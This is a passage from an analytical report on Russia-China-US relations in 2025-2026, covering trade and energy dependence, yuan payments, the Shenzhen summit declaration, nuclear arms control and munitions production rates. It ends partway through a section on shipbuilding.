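Russia therefore depends on this trade about ten times as much as China does. By the same calculation, Russia's share for the whole of 2025 was 33%, so its dependence has grown. Even after years of tariffs, China's trade with the United States was $522.7 billion in the first ten months of 2026, more than twice its trade with Russia.

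These figures mix the two countries' customs data, which never match exactly, but no plausible correction would close a tenfold gap. Price rises probably explain much of the growth in 2026. Kommersant reports that in October China paid 41% more for imported oil than a year earlier and received 13.3% less of it, so the price per tonne rose by about 63%. Those numbers cover all of China's suppliers, but oil is Russia's largest export to China. If oil becomes cheaper, Russia's share will probably fall.

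Russia's imports from China may matter more than its exports to China. China supplied 36% of Russia's imports in 2025 and took about 27% of its exports, according to the Gaidar Institute's *Outcomes of Russia’s foreign trade in 2025* (2026). Other customers will buy Russian oil if it is cheap enough, but few other countries can supply machinery and electronics, including the parts that Russian arms factories need, on this scale while Western sanctions last.

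### Cheap oil, cheaper gas and a missing pipeline

Russia sent China 101 million tonnes of oil and 49 billion cubic metres of gas in 2025, according to Info.sk's *Sharp message to the West* (2026). In November 2025 Igor Sechin, the head of the Russian oil company Rosneft, said China had saved $20 billion by buying Russian oil (S&P Global, 2025). He was trying to win more long-term contracts, so he had reason to choose a high figure. Chinese refiners were not especially loyal to Russia, buying 7.7% less of its crude in the first ten months of 2025 than a year earlier while increasing their purchases of discounted Iranian oil.

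The gas trade puts Russia in a weaker position than China, because Russia cannot easily send pipeline gas to another buyer. In 2026 China is paying about $248 per 1,000 cubic metres for gas from the Power of Siberia pipeline, while Gazprom's other customers outside the former Soviet Union pay up to $562, according to Blueconomy's *Russia, gas to China at a record 56% discount* (2026). The discount has grown from 41% in 2025 because the price for other customers rose sharply, while China's rose by about $8. Turkmenistan, which also sells gas to China by pipeline, is a better comparison. Sergei Vakulenko, an energy analyst at the Carnegie Russia Eurasia Center, calculates that China pays $40 to $60 less for Russian gas than for Turkmen gas, although Turkmen gas has further to travel to China's main consumers.

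The Power of Siberia pipeline delivered 39.4 billion cubic metres of gas to China in 2025, about a fifth of what Russia sold to Europe in its best years. A second pipeline, Power of Siberia 2, would carry up to 50 billion cubic metres a year from the Yamal peninsula in the Russian Arctic through Mongolia to China. In September 2025 Gazprom announced a binding memorandum on the project, and Moscow hoped for a contract at the May 2026 summit. Instead, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the two sides had agreed on the route and construction method but had no schedule.

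Russia and China disagree about the price of gas from the planned Power of Siberia 2 pipeline. Chinese officials told Gazprom that they would sign only if China paid what Russian customers pay, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in July by Karpenko (2026) in *China sets Russia a condition for building the Power of Siberia 2 pipeline*. Russian industry pays $120 to $130, and Moscow wants $250 to $260 from China. Analysts cited by Blueconomy estimate that Russia needs about $125 just to cover the project's costs, so China's terms would leave it almost no profit. In September Alexander Novak, a Russian deputy prime minister, said work on the contract would continue, according to RIA Novosti's *Novak describes Russia's and China's work on the contract* (2026).

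### Payments in yuan

Russian officials have said since 2024 that the two countries settle more than 90% of their trade in roubles and yuan. This keeps the payments away from American banks, which would have to block many of them. After American sanctions stopped dollar and euro trading on the Moscow Exchange in June 2024, the yuan became the main foreign currency there.

But Russia exchanged one dependence for another, because only China can issue yuan and Beijing restricts how freely they move abroad. In September 2024 yuan became so scarce in Moscow that the annual interest rate on overnight yuan loans briefly rose above 100%.

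By then Chinese banks had become wary of Russian customers. In December 2023 President Biden had authorised secondary sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. During 2024 many Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia, including some for ordinary goods. A large Chinese bank earns far more from customers who need dollars than it could from Russia, and Beijing did not force the banks to risk sanctions.

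### What joint exercises show

Chinese and Russian forces have held large exercises together since 2005. Their navies have trained together almost every year since 2012, and their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019, including one near Alaska in July 2024. In 2018 about 3,200 Chinese soldiers took part in a huge Russian exercise in Siberia. At an exercise in north-western China in 2021, Russian soldiers used Chinese weapons and vehicles, and officers from both armies used a shared command system.

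Joint exercises show that the two armed forces can plan together and operate safely close to each other. They also serve as a signal to Japan and the United States. But fighting a war together would require a permanent joint command, common plans, compatible communications and agreed access to each other's bases. The United States and South Korea have had a combined command since 1978. China and Russia have announced nothing like it, although they could be doing some planning in secret.

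The war in Ukraine is a better test of the partnership than any military exercise. North Korea, which has a defence treaty with Russia, sent more than 10,000 soldiers from late 2024, while China sent none. Russia and China could still help each other without fighting side by side. In a war over Taiwan, Russian naval and air activity in the north Pacific could tie down American and Japanese forces that would otherwise go south.

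### Frictions

**Central Asia** was part of the Soviet Union, and Russia still leads its main military alliance, but China has become the region's largest trading partner. Since December 2024 China, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan have been building a railway that will let Chinese goods travel west without crossing Russia. In September 2022, seven months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Xi visited Kazakhstan and promised to support its territorial integrity. The rivalry between Russia and China in the region has remained mild, partly because China seems content to leave the military role to Russia.

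Russia's arms sales to **India**, which has a disputed border with China, are an irritant in Russia's relationship with China. Russia kept supplying India after Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in a border clash in 2020. In May 2025 India used Russian S-400 air defence missiles against Pakistan, whose air force was flying Chinese J-10 fighters. The irritant is shrinking, as Russia's share of India's arms imports fell from 72% in 2010–14 to 36% in 2020–24.

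In October 2026 the Russian and Chinese prime ministers promised to increase freight on the Arctic sea route along Russia's northern coast and to build polar ships together. Russia controls the route closely and requires foreign ships to ask permission to use it. China, which has called itself a "near-Arctic state" since 2018, wants more access than Russia likes to give. In June 2025 The New York Times published an internal document in which officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, described China as an enemy and accused it of spying in the Arctic through mining companies and research centres. The document shows the thinking of one agency, while the Kremlin has moved closer to China.

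**North Korea** used to depend almost entirely on China. Its 2024 treaty with Russia gave it a second patron, and Beijing worries that Russian military help will push Japan, South Korea and the United States closer together. China also wants its ships to reach the sea along the Tumen River, whose last 15 kilometres or so run between Russia and North Korea. In May 2024, Xi and Putin promised talks with Pyongyang about this, and in their joint statement two years later they promised to continue the talks.

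Moscow also protects its own industries. It raised a recycling fee on cars, and imports of Chinese cars fell by 47.8% in 2025, to $9.4 billion, according to www1.ru's *China Remains Russia's Main Trading Partner, but Car Imports Halved* (2026). All of these disputes are far less serious than the Sino-Soviet split that Nixon exploited.

### The war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026 tested how much Russia and China would help a partner under attack. Neither had promised to defend Iran. If one side is attacked, Russia's treaty with Iran, signed in January 2025, only forbids the other to help the attacker.

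At their May summit, days after Trump visited Beijing, Xi and Putin condemned the attacks as a violation of international law and called for a return to negotiations, Info.sk reports. Xi told Putin that a full ceasefire was urgent and that resuming the fighting would be inadvisable, according to IENE's *Xi and Putin Signal United Front Against US in Beijing Talks* (2026).

Russia and China share this position but have different interests. A war in the Persian Gulf raises oil prices, which increases Russia's income and China's costs. It also threatens the supply of Iranian crude that had been displacing Russian oil in Chinese refineries. Beijing therefore has a stronger reason than Moscow to want the war to end quickly.

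### What each would lose if Moscow changed sides

Chinese refiners would probably keep buying Russian oil as long as it was cheap, but Russia would be more likely to lose Chinese machinery and electronics, access to yuan, and China's diplomatic support over Ukraine. It would also have to worry again about its long border with China, from which it moved troops to Ukraine in 2022.

The United States could not replace much of this. In the first nine months of 2026, Russia's trade with the whole of the Americas came to $20.3 billion, less than a tenth of its trade with China, according to Interfax. Its trade with Europe was worth $100.7 billion, but European governments decide whether to buy Russian gas again, and in January 2026 the EU adopted a law to end Russian gas imports by late 2027. Washington could lift its own sanctions, recognise Russian gains in Ukraine or limit its military presence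 in Europe, and each step would help Moscow for as long as it lasted.

China would lose less money. Russia accounts for under 4% of its trade, though that includes oil and gas delivered overland, where the American navy could not stop it. China's main loss would be strategic, because it would have a potential enemy to the north and one fewer ally in the UN Security Council, and the United States could concentrate on Asia. In July 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had told the EU's top diplomat that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because Washington would then turn its full attention to China.

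Beijing also has an inexpensive way to keep Moscow on its side. Paying $255 per 1,000 cubic metres for gas from Power of Siberia 2, instead of $125, would cost China about $6.5 billion more a year, roughly 0.03% of its projected GDP for 2026 and 0.26% of Russia's. China's refusal to pay the higher price suggests that its leaders saw little danger of losing Russia.

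## American openings to Moscow and Beijing, 2025–2026

Beijing could bargain hard over gas partly because Washington was courting China as well as Russia. Trump met Putin twice and Xi four times between his return to office in January 2025 and late November 2026. Over the same period he kept America's defence treaties with Japan, Australia and the NATO countries, and his officials continued planning to deter China in Asia.

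### From a UN vote to Alaska

On 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution, proposed by Ukraine and its European supporters, that called on Russia to withdraw. The vote was 93 to 18, with 65 abstentions. The United States voted against it alongside Russia, Belarus and North Korea, and China abstained. Later that day the Security Council adopted a much shorter American text, which called for a swift end to the war and did not blame Russia for it. The United States, China and Russia voted in favour, while Britain, France and the Council's three other European members abstained.

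The three great powers voted together on the war 21 months before they met in Shenzhen. This is weak evidence of a common policy, because the text they voted on imposed no duties. The main damage was to Washington's relations with Europe.

Trump and Putin met on 15 August 2025 at a military base in Alaska. Trump wanted a ceasefire but did not get one. Within a day he had dropped the demand and accepted Putin's preference for negotiating a full settlement while the fighting continued. Less than three weeks later Putin was in Beijing, and Gazprom announced its memorandum on the Power of Siberia 2 pipeline. If Trump was attempting a reverse Kissinger, the Alaska meeting did not visibly loosen Russia's ties to China. In October Trump called off a second summit, planned for Budapest, and imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies.

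The overtures resumed within weeks. American and Russian officials drew up a 28-point peace plan that included long-term economic cooperation in energy, rare earths, AI and data centres, according to Axios' *Trump embraces great power cooperation with China and Russia*, published that December. Trump's envoys also pressed Ukraine to give up all of the Donbas, an eastern region that Russia had only partly conquered. The offer on AI would have been a large change in American policy, because Washington had banned the sale of advanced chips to Russia since 2022 and Russia has almost none of its own.

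### The National Security Strategy

The White House published a new National Security Strategy on 4 December 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking a Trump Twist of the National Security Strategy*, Rebecca Lissner calls it a radical departure from Trump's 2017 strategy. Axios concluded that Trump had opened the age of great-power competition in his first term and was working to end it in his second.

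That conclusion fits Russia better than China. The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025) treated Russia mainly as a European problem that American diplomats would help to manage. It called a quick negotiated end to the war in Ukraine a core American interest. The administration also wanted to restore "strategic stability" with Russia, which usually means a balance in which neither side has a reason to strike first with nuclear weapons, and it wanted NATO to stop expanding, as Moscow has long demanded. The strategy's harshest language was for European governments, which it accused of censorship and of migration policies that risked "civilizational erasure".

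The administration was willing to trade with China as long as the trade was balanced and avoided sensitive goods. But it also said that Chinese subsidies, industrial espionage and threats to rare earth supplies had to end. It proposed to combine the $30 trillion American economy with those of allies and partners, worth another $35 trillion, so that no competitor could dominate them. It made deterring a war over Taiwan a priority and asked allies near China for more access to their ports and bases.

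In its strategy, the White House rejected global domination as an American goal and promised to stop other states from dominating the world or, in some cases, a single region. It called the outsized influence of strong nations "a timeless truth". Axios took the strategy as a sign that Trump accepts spheres of influence as the price of stability. He claims one in the Americas, where the strategy calls for American pre-eminence. But a sphere of influence exists only if the other great powers accept it, and the administration was not offering to accept a Chinese one in Asia.

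On 23 January 2026 the Pentagon released a National Defense Strategy that still emphasised deterring China, according to *What Does the Trump Administration's New National Defense Strategy Say About China?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Another CSIS analysis, *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, found that the planners no longer treated a conventional war with Russia as a main reason for the size of American forces, and that strong support for Taiwan continued.

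### The reported "Core Five"

Days after the strategy came out, Defense One's *‘Make Europe Great Again’ and more from a longer version* (2025) reported that a longer, unpublished version had circulated first. Defense One, an American military news site, said it had reviewed this version, in which officials proposed a "Core 5" of the United States, China, Russia, India and Japan. The five would hold regular summits on set themes, as the G7 does, but without the G7's requirement that members be wealthy and democratic. The first theme would be security in the Middle East, specifically relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia.

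The White House denied the report. Its spokeswoman Anna Kelly told Defense One, "No alternative, private, or classified version exists." She added that people distant from the president leak other "so-called" versions. That remark leaves open whether someone in the government wrote such a draft without the president's approval.

The proposal resembles Trump's public statements. In the summer of 2025 he called Russia's expulsion from the G8 a very big mistake and suggested that China could join too. A White House official from his first term told Politico that the proposal was "not completely shocking", according to ThePrint's *G7 out, C5 in*. None of this confirms that the proposal was ever American policy.

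If the Core Five existed, it would be a concert of powers rather than a bloc. India and Japan have territorial disputes with China, and Japan and Russia have never signed a peace treaty ending the Second World War. Japan and India would also find it awkward to share a policy with Beijing while cooperating with Washington to restrain it.

### Three meetings with Xi

Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in October 2025. The following month Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, suggested that Japan might respond militarily to a Chinese attack on Taiwan, and Beijing reacted furiously. Trump sided with Beijing and urged her to calm down, according to Axios.

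Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, days before Putin did. He met Xi again in September, when the two governments also announced talks on AI. They met for the third time that year in Shenzhen on 19 November, just before the three-way summit with Putin. Xi said that relations had been "generally stable and improved" during Trump's presidency, and Trump asked him to buy more from American farmers, according to an Associated Press report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

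Friendlier relations had resolved few disputes. Shortly before the summit, the US Treasury Secretary and Trade Representative met a Chinese vice-premier and said afterwards that China had not fully kept its 2025 promises to buy farm goods and ease sales of rare earths. Trump nevertheless held off on tougher chip restrictions, suggesting that he did not want to insult China.

He also met Putin alone in Shenzhen, for the first time since Alaska. By then he had rejected new sanctions on Russia.

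### The Declaration toward Peace

Before the summit, the Trump administration surprised many observers by pushing for talks on reducing nuclear weapons, as Höller (2026) reported in *Trump seeks nuclear cuts at summit with Putin and Xi*. The three leaders instead issued a declaration of about 220 words, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026).

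| Clause | What the three agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. United Nations | To reform the UN so that it can respond better to global challenges | Which reforms, and by when |
| 2. Fuel | That they "plan to increase" the production and supply of refined petroleum products | Quantities, dates and each country's share |
| 3. Courts | That the immunity of state officials is of paramount importance, and that international courts must not abuse their jurisdiction | Any joint action against a court |
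| 4. Nuclear weapons | That a nuclear war must never be fought, and that they "will conduct a dialogue" on nuclear risks and proliferation | Dates, participants and any limit on weapons |

None of this is legally binding, and the only date in the text is the date of the meeting. Some clauses could still have more effect than others.

**UN reform** is the hardest of the four. Amending the UN Charter requires the votes of two-thirds of the member states and ratification by all five permanent members of the Security Council. The three powers can block any reform, but to pass one they need Britain, France and more than a hundred other governments. They also disagree about who should get a permanent seat. Review Nepal's *Three Powers, One Table, Unfinished Wars* notes that Moscow opposes seats for Germany and Japan. Beijing has long opposed one for Japan.

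**The fuel clause** came while the conflict with Iran was disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. China controls its fuel exports through quotas, so Beijing could act on the clause simply by raising them. Russia would find it harder, because Ukrainian drones have repeatedly hit its refineries, and in 2025 it restricted petrol exports to prevent shortages at home. Russia would gain most from the clause if other governments took it as a reason to relax sanctions on Russian oil products, though the three leaders did not mention sanctions.

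The declaration's clause on courts is the closest the three countries come to a common policy towards outsiders. In it they endorsed "the principle of state consent", which bears directly on how the International Criminal Court works. The court can prosecute a crime committed on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, even if the suspect's own country never has. Ukraine had accepted it by a special declaration years before becoming a member in 2025, so the court could issue a warrant for Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. The court's founding treaty gives heads of state no immunity. JNS's *Trump, Xi and Putin issue ‘peace declaration’ at historic summit* observes that the clause could also help Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, who is also subject to a warrant. But the court's members still have a legal duty to arrest both men if they visit. Jonathan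 Eyal of RUSI told Reuters that the pushback against courts and international norms was the most interesting part of the declaration.

**The nuclear clause** repeats an old sentence and adds a promise of a three-way dialogue. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first agreed in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". All five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting at nuclear use. The day before the summit, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026) argued that a commitment by the leaders, together with clear directives to start three-way talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment but published no directives.

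The leaders did not mention AI, Ukraine, Iran, Taiwan or limits on warheads in their three-way declaration. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a scathing commentary for Newsweek, Croucher (2026) writes that Putin and Trump had both raised Ukraine in the talks. He points out that Reagan and Gorbachev at least named Afghanistan in their joint statement of 1987. Trump said that he and Xi had agreed AI guardrails were a good thing, but the three leaders left AI out of the text.

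### New START and China's objections to limits

The nuclear clause matters more than it would have a year earlier, because no treaty now limits the largest arsenals. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on at most 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two countries exchanged data every six months.

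New START was failing well before it expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty expired if Washington did the same, but the two sides reached no formal agreement. Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernised" deal that included China. Both countries can now deploy more warheads quickly without building new missiles, because many of their existing missiles carry fewer warheads than they could.

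China refuses to join mainly because its stockpile is much smaller, at about 620 warheads compared with 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia. If all three cut by a third, China would have about 410 left, the United States 2,470 and Russia 2,930, and China would be bound to a smaller arsenal than either. A common ceiling at China's current level would require the United States and Russia to give up more than four-fifths of their stockpiles, while a higher one would let China keep building. Beijing says the two larger powers should make deep cuts first.

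Missile defence makes a small arsenal harder to limit. As an illustration, if a surprise attack destroyed nine-tenths of Russia's or China's warheads, Russia would still have about 440, but China would have only about 60. An American shield that could stop 60 warheads would then leave China unable to retaliate, while Russia could still destroy American cities. The Trump administration is planning such a shield, called Golden Dome. American planners would also learn from inspections where China's weapons are and how many of its new missile silos are empty, and this information is most useful against a small force.

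Other agreements might be easier to reach. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that the three countries start by agreeing to notify one another of missile launches. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and with China, and China voluntarily gave notice of missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. China could also set up a round-the-clock communications centre like those in Washington and Moscow. The United States used those centres on 11 September 2001 to reassure the Kremlin that American forces were not preparing to attack Russia.

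A more ambitious step would be a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers for each country, the former New START limit. The arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis expects China to stay below that number even if it filled all its launchers, so the limit would require little of Beijing at first and do little to slow its build-up. Without inspections, the United States and Russia would have to rely on satellites and spies to check China's compliance.

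### Manila, two days earlier

Trump had come to Shenzhen from Manila, where on 17 November he met the prime ministers of Japan, India and Australia, three of China's rivals, at a summit of the Quad. The four countries use this group to cooperate on security and technology in Asia. The Manila summit was their first in more than two years, as Mohan reports in *Quad leaders back $85 mn AI push*. India was due to host one in 2025, but its relations with Washington had soured.

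In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026), the four leaders opposed any attempt to change the status quo "by force or coercion" and expressed grave concern about "arbitrary export restrictions". They did not name China, but it was clearly the target, since it has restricted exports of rare earths. They also announced that their patrol aircraft are due to fly together in a Quad exercise for the first time in 2027, and that a forum for business leaders will meet in India early that year.

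They also endorsed a "Super Intelligence Accelerator" to fund and coordinate access to trusted AI across the region. The Trump administration calls AI in general "Super Intelligence", whereas researchers use "superintelligence" to mean AI far beyond human ability. The other three governments were evidently uneasy with the term, because a footnote explains that in Australia, India and Japan it refers to artificial intelligence. Trump said the aim was for critical technology to be led by nations that "share our values and our shared interests", according to NDTV's *In Manila, PM Modi And Trump Give Quad New Strategic Direction*. Two days later he was in Shenzhen with Xi and Putin.

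The foreign ministers had announced the scheme in Atlanta on 31 October, with more than $85 million in assistance (Jha, 2026, *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans*). This is a small sum in AI. It would buy fewer than 3,000 advanced AI chips at around $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. The money could pay for training, technical advice and rented computing, but it could not give the region a serious AI industry of its own.

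The Quad statement is no more binding than the Shenzhen declaration, but it includes a budget, an exercise and a forum, all of which outsiders can check in 2027. The Quad is not a bloc either, since India still buys Russian oil and weapons and avoids alliances. But at least on technology, the United States has made more concrete plans with Japan, India and Australia than the three great powers have made together.

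### How allies reacted

European governments had been uneasy about Trump's dealings with both powers since the strategy came out. Chatham House, a London think tank, wrote in its comment *Trump’s new national security strategy* (2025) that the document had landed "with a thud across Europe and to toasts in Beijing and Moscow". It advised other countries to hedge by keeping several partners so as not to depend on one. Torrey Taussig, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Politico that a Core Five without any European member would make Europeans think Washington saw Russia as their continent's leading power.

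Before the Shenzhen summit, allies feared that Trump would stray from nuclear weapons into other subjects or strengthen Putin and Xi, according to *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026). Smaller countries also worried that the three would divide the world into spheres of influence or settle Ukraine's future without consulting Kyiv. The summit declaration did neither. On the day of the summit, European allies met in Berlin, where Trump's envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner were due to discuss the war with Ukrainian and European officials, so Ukraine was still at least formally included in the talks.

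Britain and France also have an interest in the nuclear dialogue, because any limit low enough to matter to China could soon affect their combined arsenal of roughly 500 warheads. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks their participation could help persuade China to join nuclear agreements, but expects both to be reluctant to take part.

In Asia, Japan has the most reason for concern. Takaichi had already seen Trump take Beijing's side in a quarrel over Taiwan, which lies just over 100 kilometres from Japan's nearest island. Indian officials took some comfort in the order of Trump's trip, stressing that he had met the Quad before he met Xi. But Japan, Australia and Taiwan cannot tell from a public statement in Manila what Trump might concede to Xi in private.

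### After the summit

The days after the summit produced little. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the three countries would keep coordinating at working level. According to Sputnik's *Putin Briefs Security Council on Outcome of Talks With XI, Trump* (2026), a Russian state media report, Putin briefed his Security Council on 24 November, and his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia, the United States and Ukraine had not yet set dates for their next round of talks. By 26 November Yuri Ushakov, Putin's foreign policy aide, had said that diplomats would continue the Shenzhen discussions but that China, Russia and the United States had not planned separate consultations on nuclear risk (Life.ru, *Ushakov: Russia, China and the US will continue discussing nuclear risks*, 2026).

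On this record, the three powers meet none of the conditions for a bloc. They share an attitude towards international courts but have no common policy on Ukraine, Iran, Taiwan, trade or AI. Russia is still at war with Ukraine, which receives Western arms, and the United States is still planning to defend Taiwan against China.

The three countries have also made only small sacrifices, and they have not made them together. Washington has angered European allies by moving closer to Moscow, but China and Russia have given up nothing comparable in return. China did not agree to limits on its warheads, and Russia did not stop its war. Increasing fuel production might cost money, but none of the three has said how much it will produce.

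No serious quarrel has yet tested the understanding. Trump's Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment". The trade truce with China expires by 10 January 2027, so the first test could come within weeks.

The Shenzhen summit comes closer to a concert of powers. Afterward, Xi called for regular high-level exchanges and better ways to prevent crises. A concert would require the three powers to meet again, and they have promised to do so only for the nuclear dialogue.

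## Weapons production and the choice of partners

How much a government needs a truce or a partner depends partly on whether its factories can replace the weapons its forces use. The war on Iran had badly depleted US stocks of interceptor missiles by the time Trump arrived in Shenzhen. Russia's arms industry had grown severalfold since 2021. China builds more than half of the world's merchant ships and has not fought a major war since 1979.

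### How long a stock lasts

Suppose an army has a stock *S* of some weapon, uses *u* a day and receives *p* new ones a day. Its stock falls by *u* − *p* a day, so it lasts *S*/(*u* − *p*) days. If *p* is at least as large as *u*, the army never runs out.

An army with *S* shells in store and *p* new ones a day can fire *p* + *S*/*T* shells a day throughout a war of *T* days. With 10,000 shells in store and 20 new ones a day, it can fire 120 a day for 100 days, and five-sixths of them come from the store. Over 1,000 days it can fire only 30 a day, and two-thirds come from the factories, so output matters more than stockpiles in a long war.

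Armies do not fire at a steady rate, and they cut back as they run low. The results below therefore give only a rough idea of how serious a shortage is and cannot reliably predict when it will start.

### American interceptors in the Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran lasted 39 days before a ceasefire in April 2026. Two types of interceptor provided most of the defense against Iran's ballistic missiles: Patriot, which 18 other countries also use, and THAAD, which reaches higher and farther. American inventories are secret, so the inventory figures below are CSIS estimates, reported by Small Wars Journal for Patriot and by the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production* (2026) for THAAD. The delivery rates come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, which reports that factories make about 650 of the newest Patriots a year, half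 of them for American forces, and 96 THAAD interceptors.

| | Patriot | THAAD |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the war (*S*) | 2,330 | 452 |
| Fired in 39 days | 1,060–1,430 | 190–220 |
| Used per day (*u*) | 27–37 | 4.9–5.6 |
| Delivered per day (*p*) | 0.9 | 0.26 at most |
| Stock lasts, at that rate | 65–89 days | 84–98 days |

The daily averages don't show how steeply Iran's launches fell. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days, but its launches were down by 90% after a week, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds*. CSIS therefore concluded that the United States had enough missiles for any plausible course of the Iran war, and that the danger lay in a later war with China, which has thousands of missiles.

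Higher output would have made little difference in the first three months. If American forces had already been receiving the 2,000 Patriots a year that Lockheed Martin plans to make by 2030, their stock would have lasted 75 to 107 days instead of 65 to 89. Output matters much more for rebuilding the stock. At 325 a year, the United States needs four years to replace the roughly 1,300 it fired before the ceasefire.

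Fighting resumed in July. By early August, CSIS put the Patriot stock at 759 to 827 interceptors and the THAAD stock at 234 to 278. CNN's *US military has used up nearly 80% of key missile interceptors* (Cohen, Sciutto and Britzky, 2026) gives a worse figure for THAAD, citing two people familiar with an internal inventory report. CSIS's THAAD estimate implies a loss of 38% to 48%, and outsiders cannot determine which figure is right. The Pentagon told CNN that it had everything it needed, and Trump wrote that the country had "massive amounts" of munitions.

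Extra funding can shorten the wait only slowly. CSIS estimates that an order takes about 52 months from the budget request to the delivery of the last missile. Passing the budget and signing a contract takes a few months, the first missile arrives at least 36 months later, and the rest of the batch takes another 12. The Army asked for 3,203 Patriot missiles in its 2027 budget, and Park expects the first of them in May 2029. American ships fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, and he expects the stockpile to return to its pre-war size in late 2030.

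American industry had little spare capacity because the government had asked it to cut what it had. In 1993 the Pentagon told defence executives to merge or find other business, and the number of prime contractors in aerospace and defence fell from 51 to 5, according to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*. Munitions also lose funding to ships and aircraft, because those are visible for 30 years while missiles sit in bunkers.

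The government is now spending heavily to reverse this. Lockheed won a $58.6 billion contract for Patriots in July 2026 and a $35.3 billion one for THAAD in June, according to Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'*. Planned THAAD capacity is 400 a year. Gulf News notes that Trump was referring to capacity under construction rather than present output, and that solid rocket motors are the tightest constraint on production.

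### Artillery shells in Ukraine

Russia had up to 20 million shells, rockets and mortar rounds in reserve before its full-scale invasion, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. In spring 2022 its forces fired up to 60,000 a day. Its factories had made about 400,000 rounds in 2021, or 1,100 a day (Defense News, *Estonian spies believe Europe’s collective deterrence push is working*, 2026). At those rates the reserve would have lasted about 340 days. Russia made most of it last two years by cutting its fire to between 10,000 and 15,000 rounds a day, and later had to ration ammunition.

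By 2025 Russian output had reached about 7 million rounds a year, or 19,000 a day. If Russian guns still used 10,000 to 15,000 a day, the stock would grow by 1.5 to 3.4 million rounds a year, even without the 5 to 7 million that Russia has bought from Iran and North Korea since 2023.

Ukrainian officials estimated that North Korea supplied about half of the artillery ammunition Russia fired in the second half of 2025. If Russia makes more than it fires, it should not need so much help. Russia may be storing much of its own output for another war, as the Estonian service thinks likely, or the estimate of its output may be too high.

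Russia's shell production also has weak points, since only one plant in the country makes the acid mixture used for propellant on an industrial scale, and only two make concentrated nitric acid in quantity. Russian artillery attacks fell by about a quarter between October and November 2026, which the Ukrainian veteran Yevhen Dykyi attributed mainly to worn barrels that Russian industry cannot replace fast enough (Interia's *Rosja ma problem z lufami* (2026)). Cazalet's *Russia’s munitions race will be decided by the slowest layer* (2026) argues that the slowest part of the system sets the limit.

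Ukraine needs about a million shells a year and makes half of them, according to *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem* (Axe, 2026). Its allies supply the rest, mostly through a Czech-led buying scheme. Without these deliveries, Ukraine's stocks would shrink by nearly 1,400 shells a day.

### Missiles and drones

Russia's missile attacks show how production limits the rate of fire in a long war. Ukrainian military intelligence estimated in October 2026 that Russia makes up to 65 Iskander-M ballistic missiles a month and about 40 RM-48Us, which are air defence missiles adapted to hit ground targets (24 Kanal's *Россия накопила до 700 баллистических ракет и более 6 тысяч ударных дронов* (2026)). Between January and 27 August, Russia fired 794 Iskander-Ms, RM-48Us and North Korean KN-23s (Shumlianskyi's *How many more missiles does Russia have* (2026)). That is about 100 a month, close to the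 estimated output. Russia fired 174 in July, a rate at which a stock of 700 would have lasted about ten months even with continued production, but in August it fired about 100 again.

The government that produced these estimates is asking its allies for more interceptors, so it has reason to choose high figures. The imbalance is clear even if the estimates are too high by half. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said in October that the United States was delivering about 12 interceptors a month, roughly a quarter of the number under Biden (RMF24's *Rosjanie będą mieli czym strzelać. Nowe doniesienia o pokaźnych zapasach* (2026)).

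Russia has increased drone output faster than missile output. The same Ukrainian estimate puts production of long-range drones at about 10,000 a month, including decoys, although the figures for the main types add up to fewer than 7,000. Russia began assembling Iranian-designed Shahed drones, which it calls Gerans, only in 2023. The United States copied the same design for its LUCAS drone but had too few of them in the Iran war to match Iranian salvos. In late 2025 the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones of all sizes a year and wanted at least a million within two to three years.

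### Ships, and civilian industry that can change over

China's advantage is clearest in shipbuilding. Its share of world output rose from under 5% in 2000 to more than 53% in 2025, while the American share fell to 0.11% in 2024 and effectively zero in 2025, according to CSIS's *Charting a New Course*. Chinese yards took about 72% of new orders in the first half of 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Chinese shipyards double their new order volume in first half of 2026*, 2026). The United States has over 70% fewer active commercial yards than it did in 1975 (OECD, 2026).

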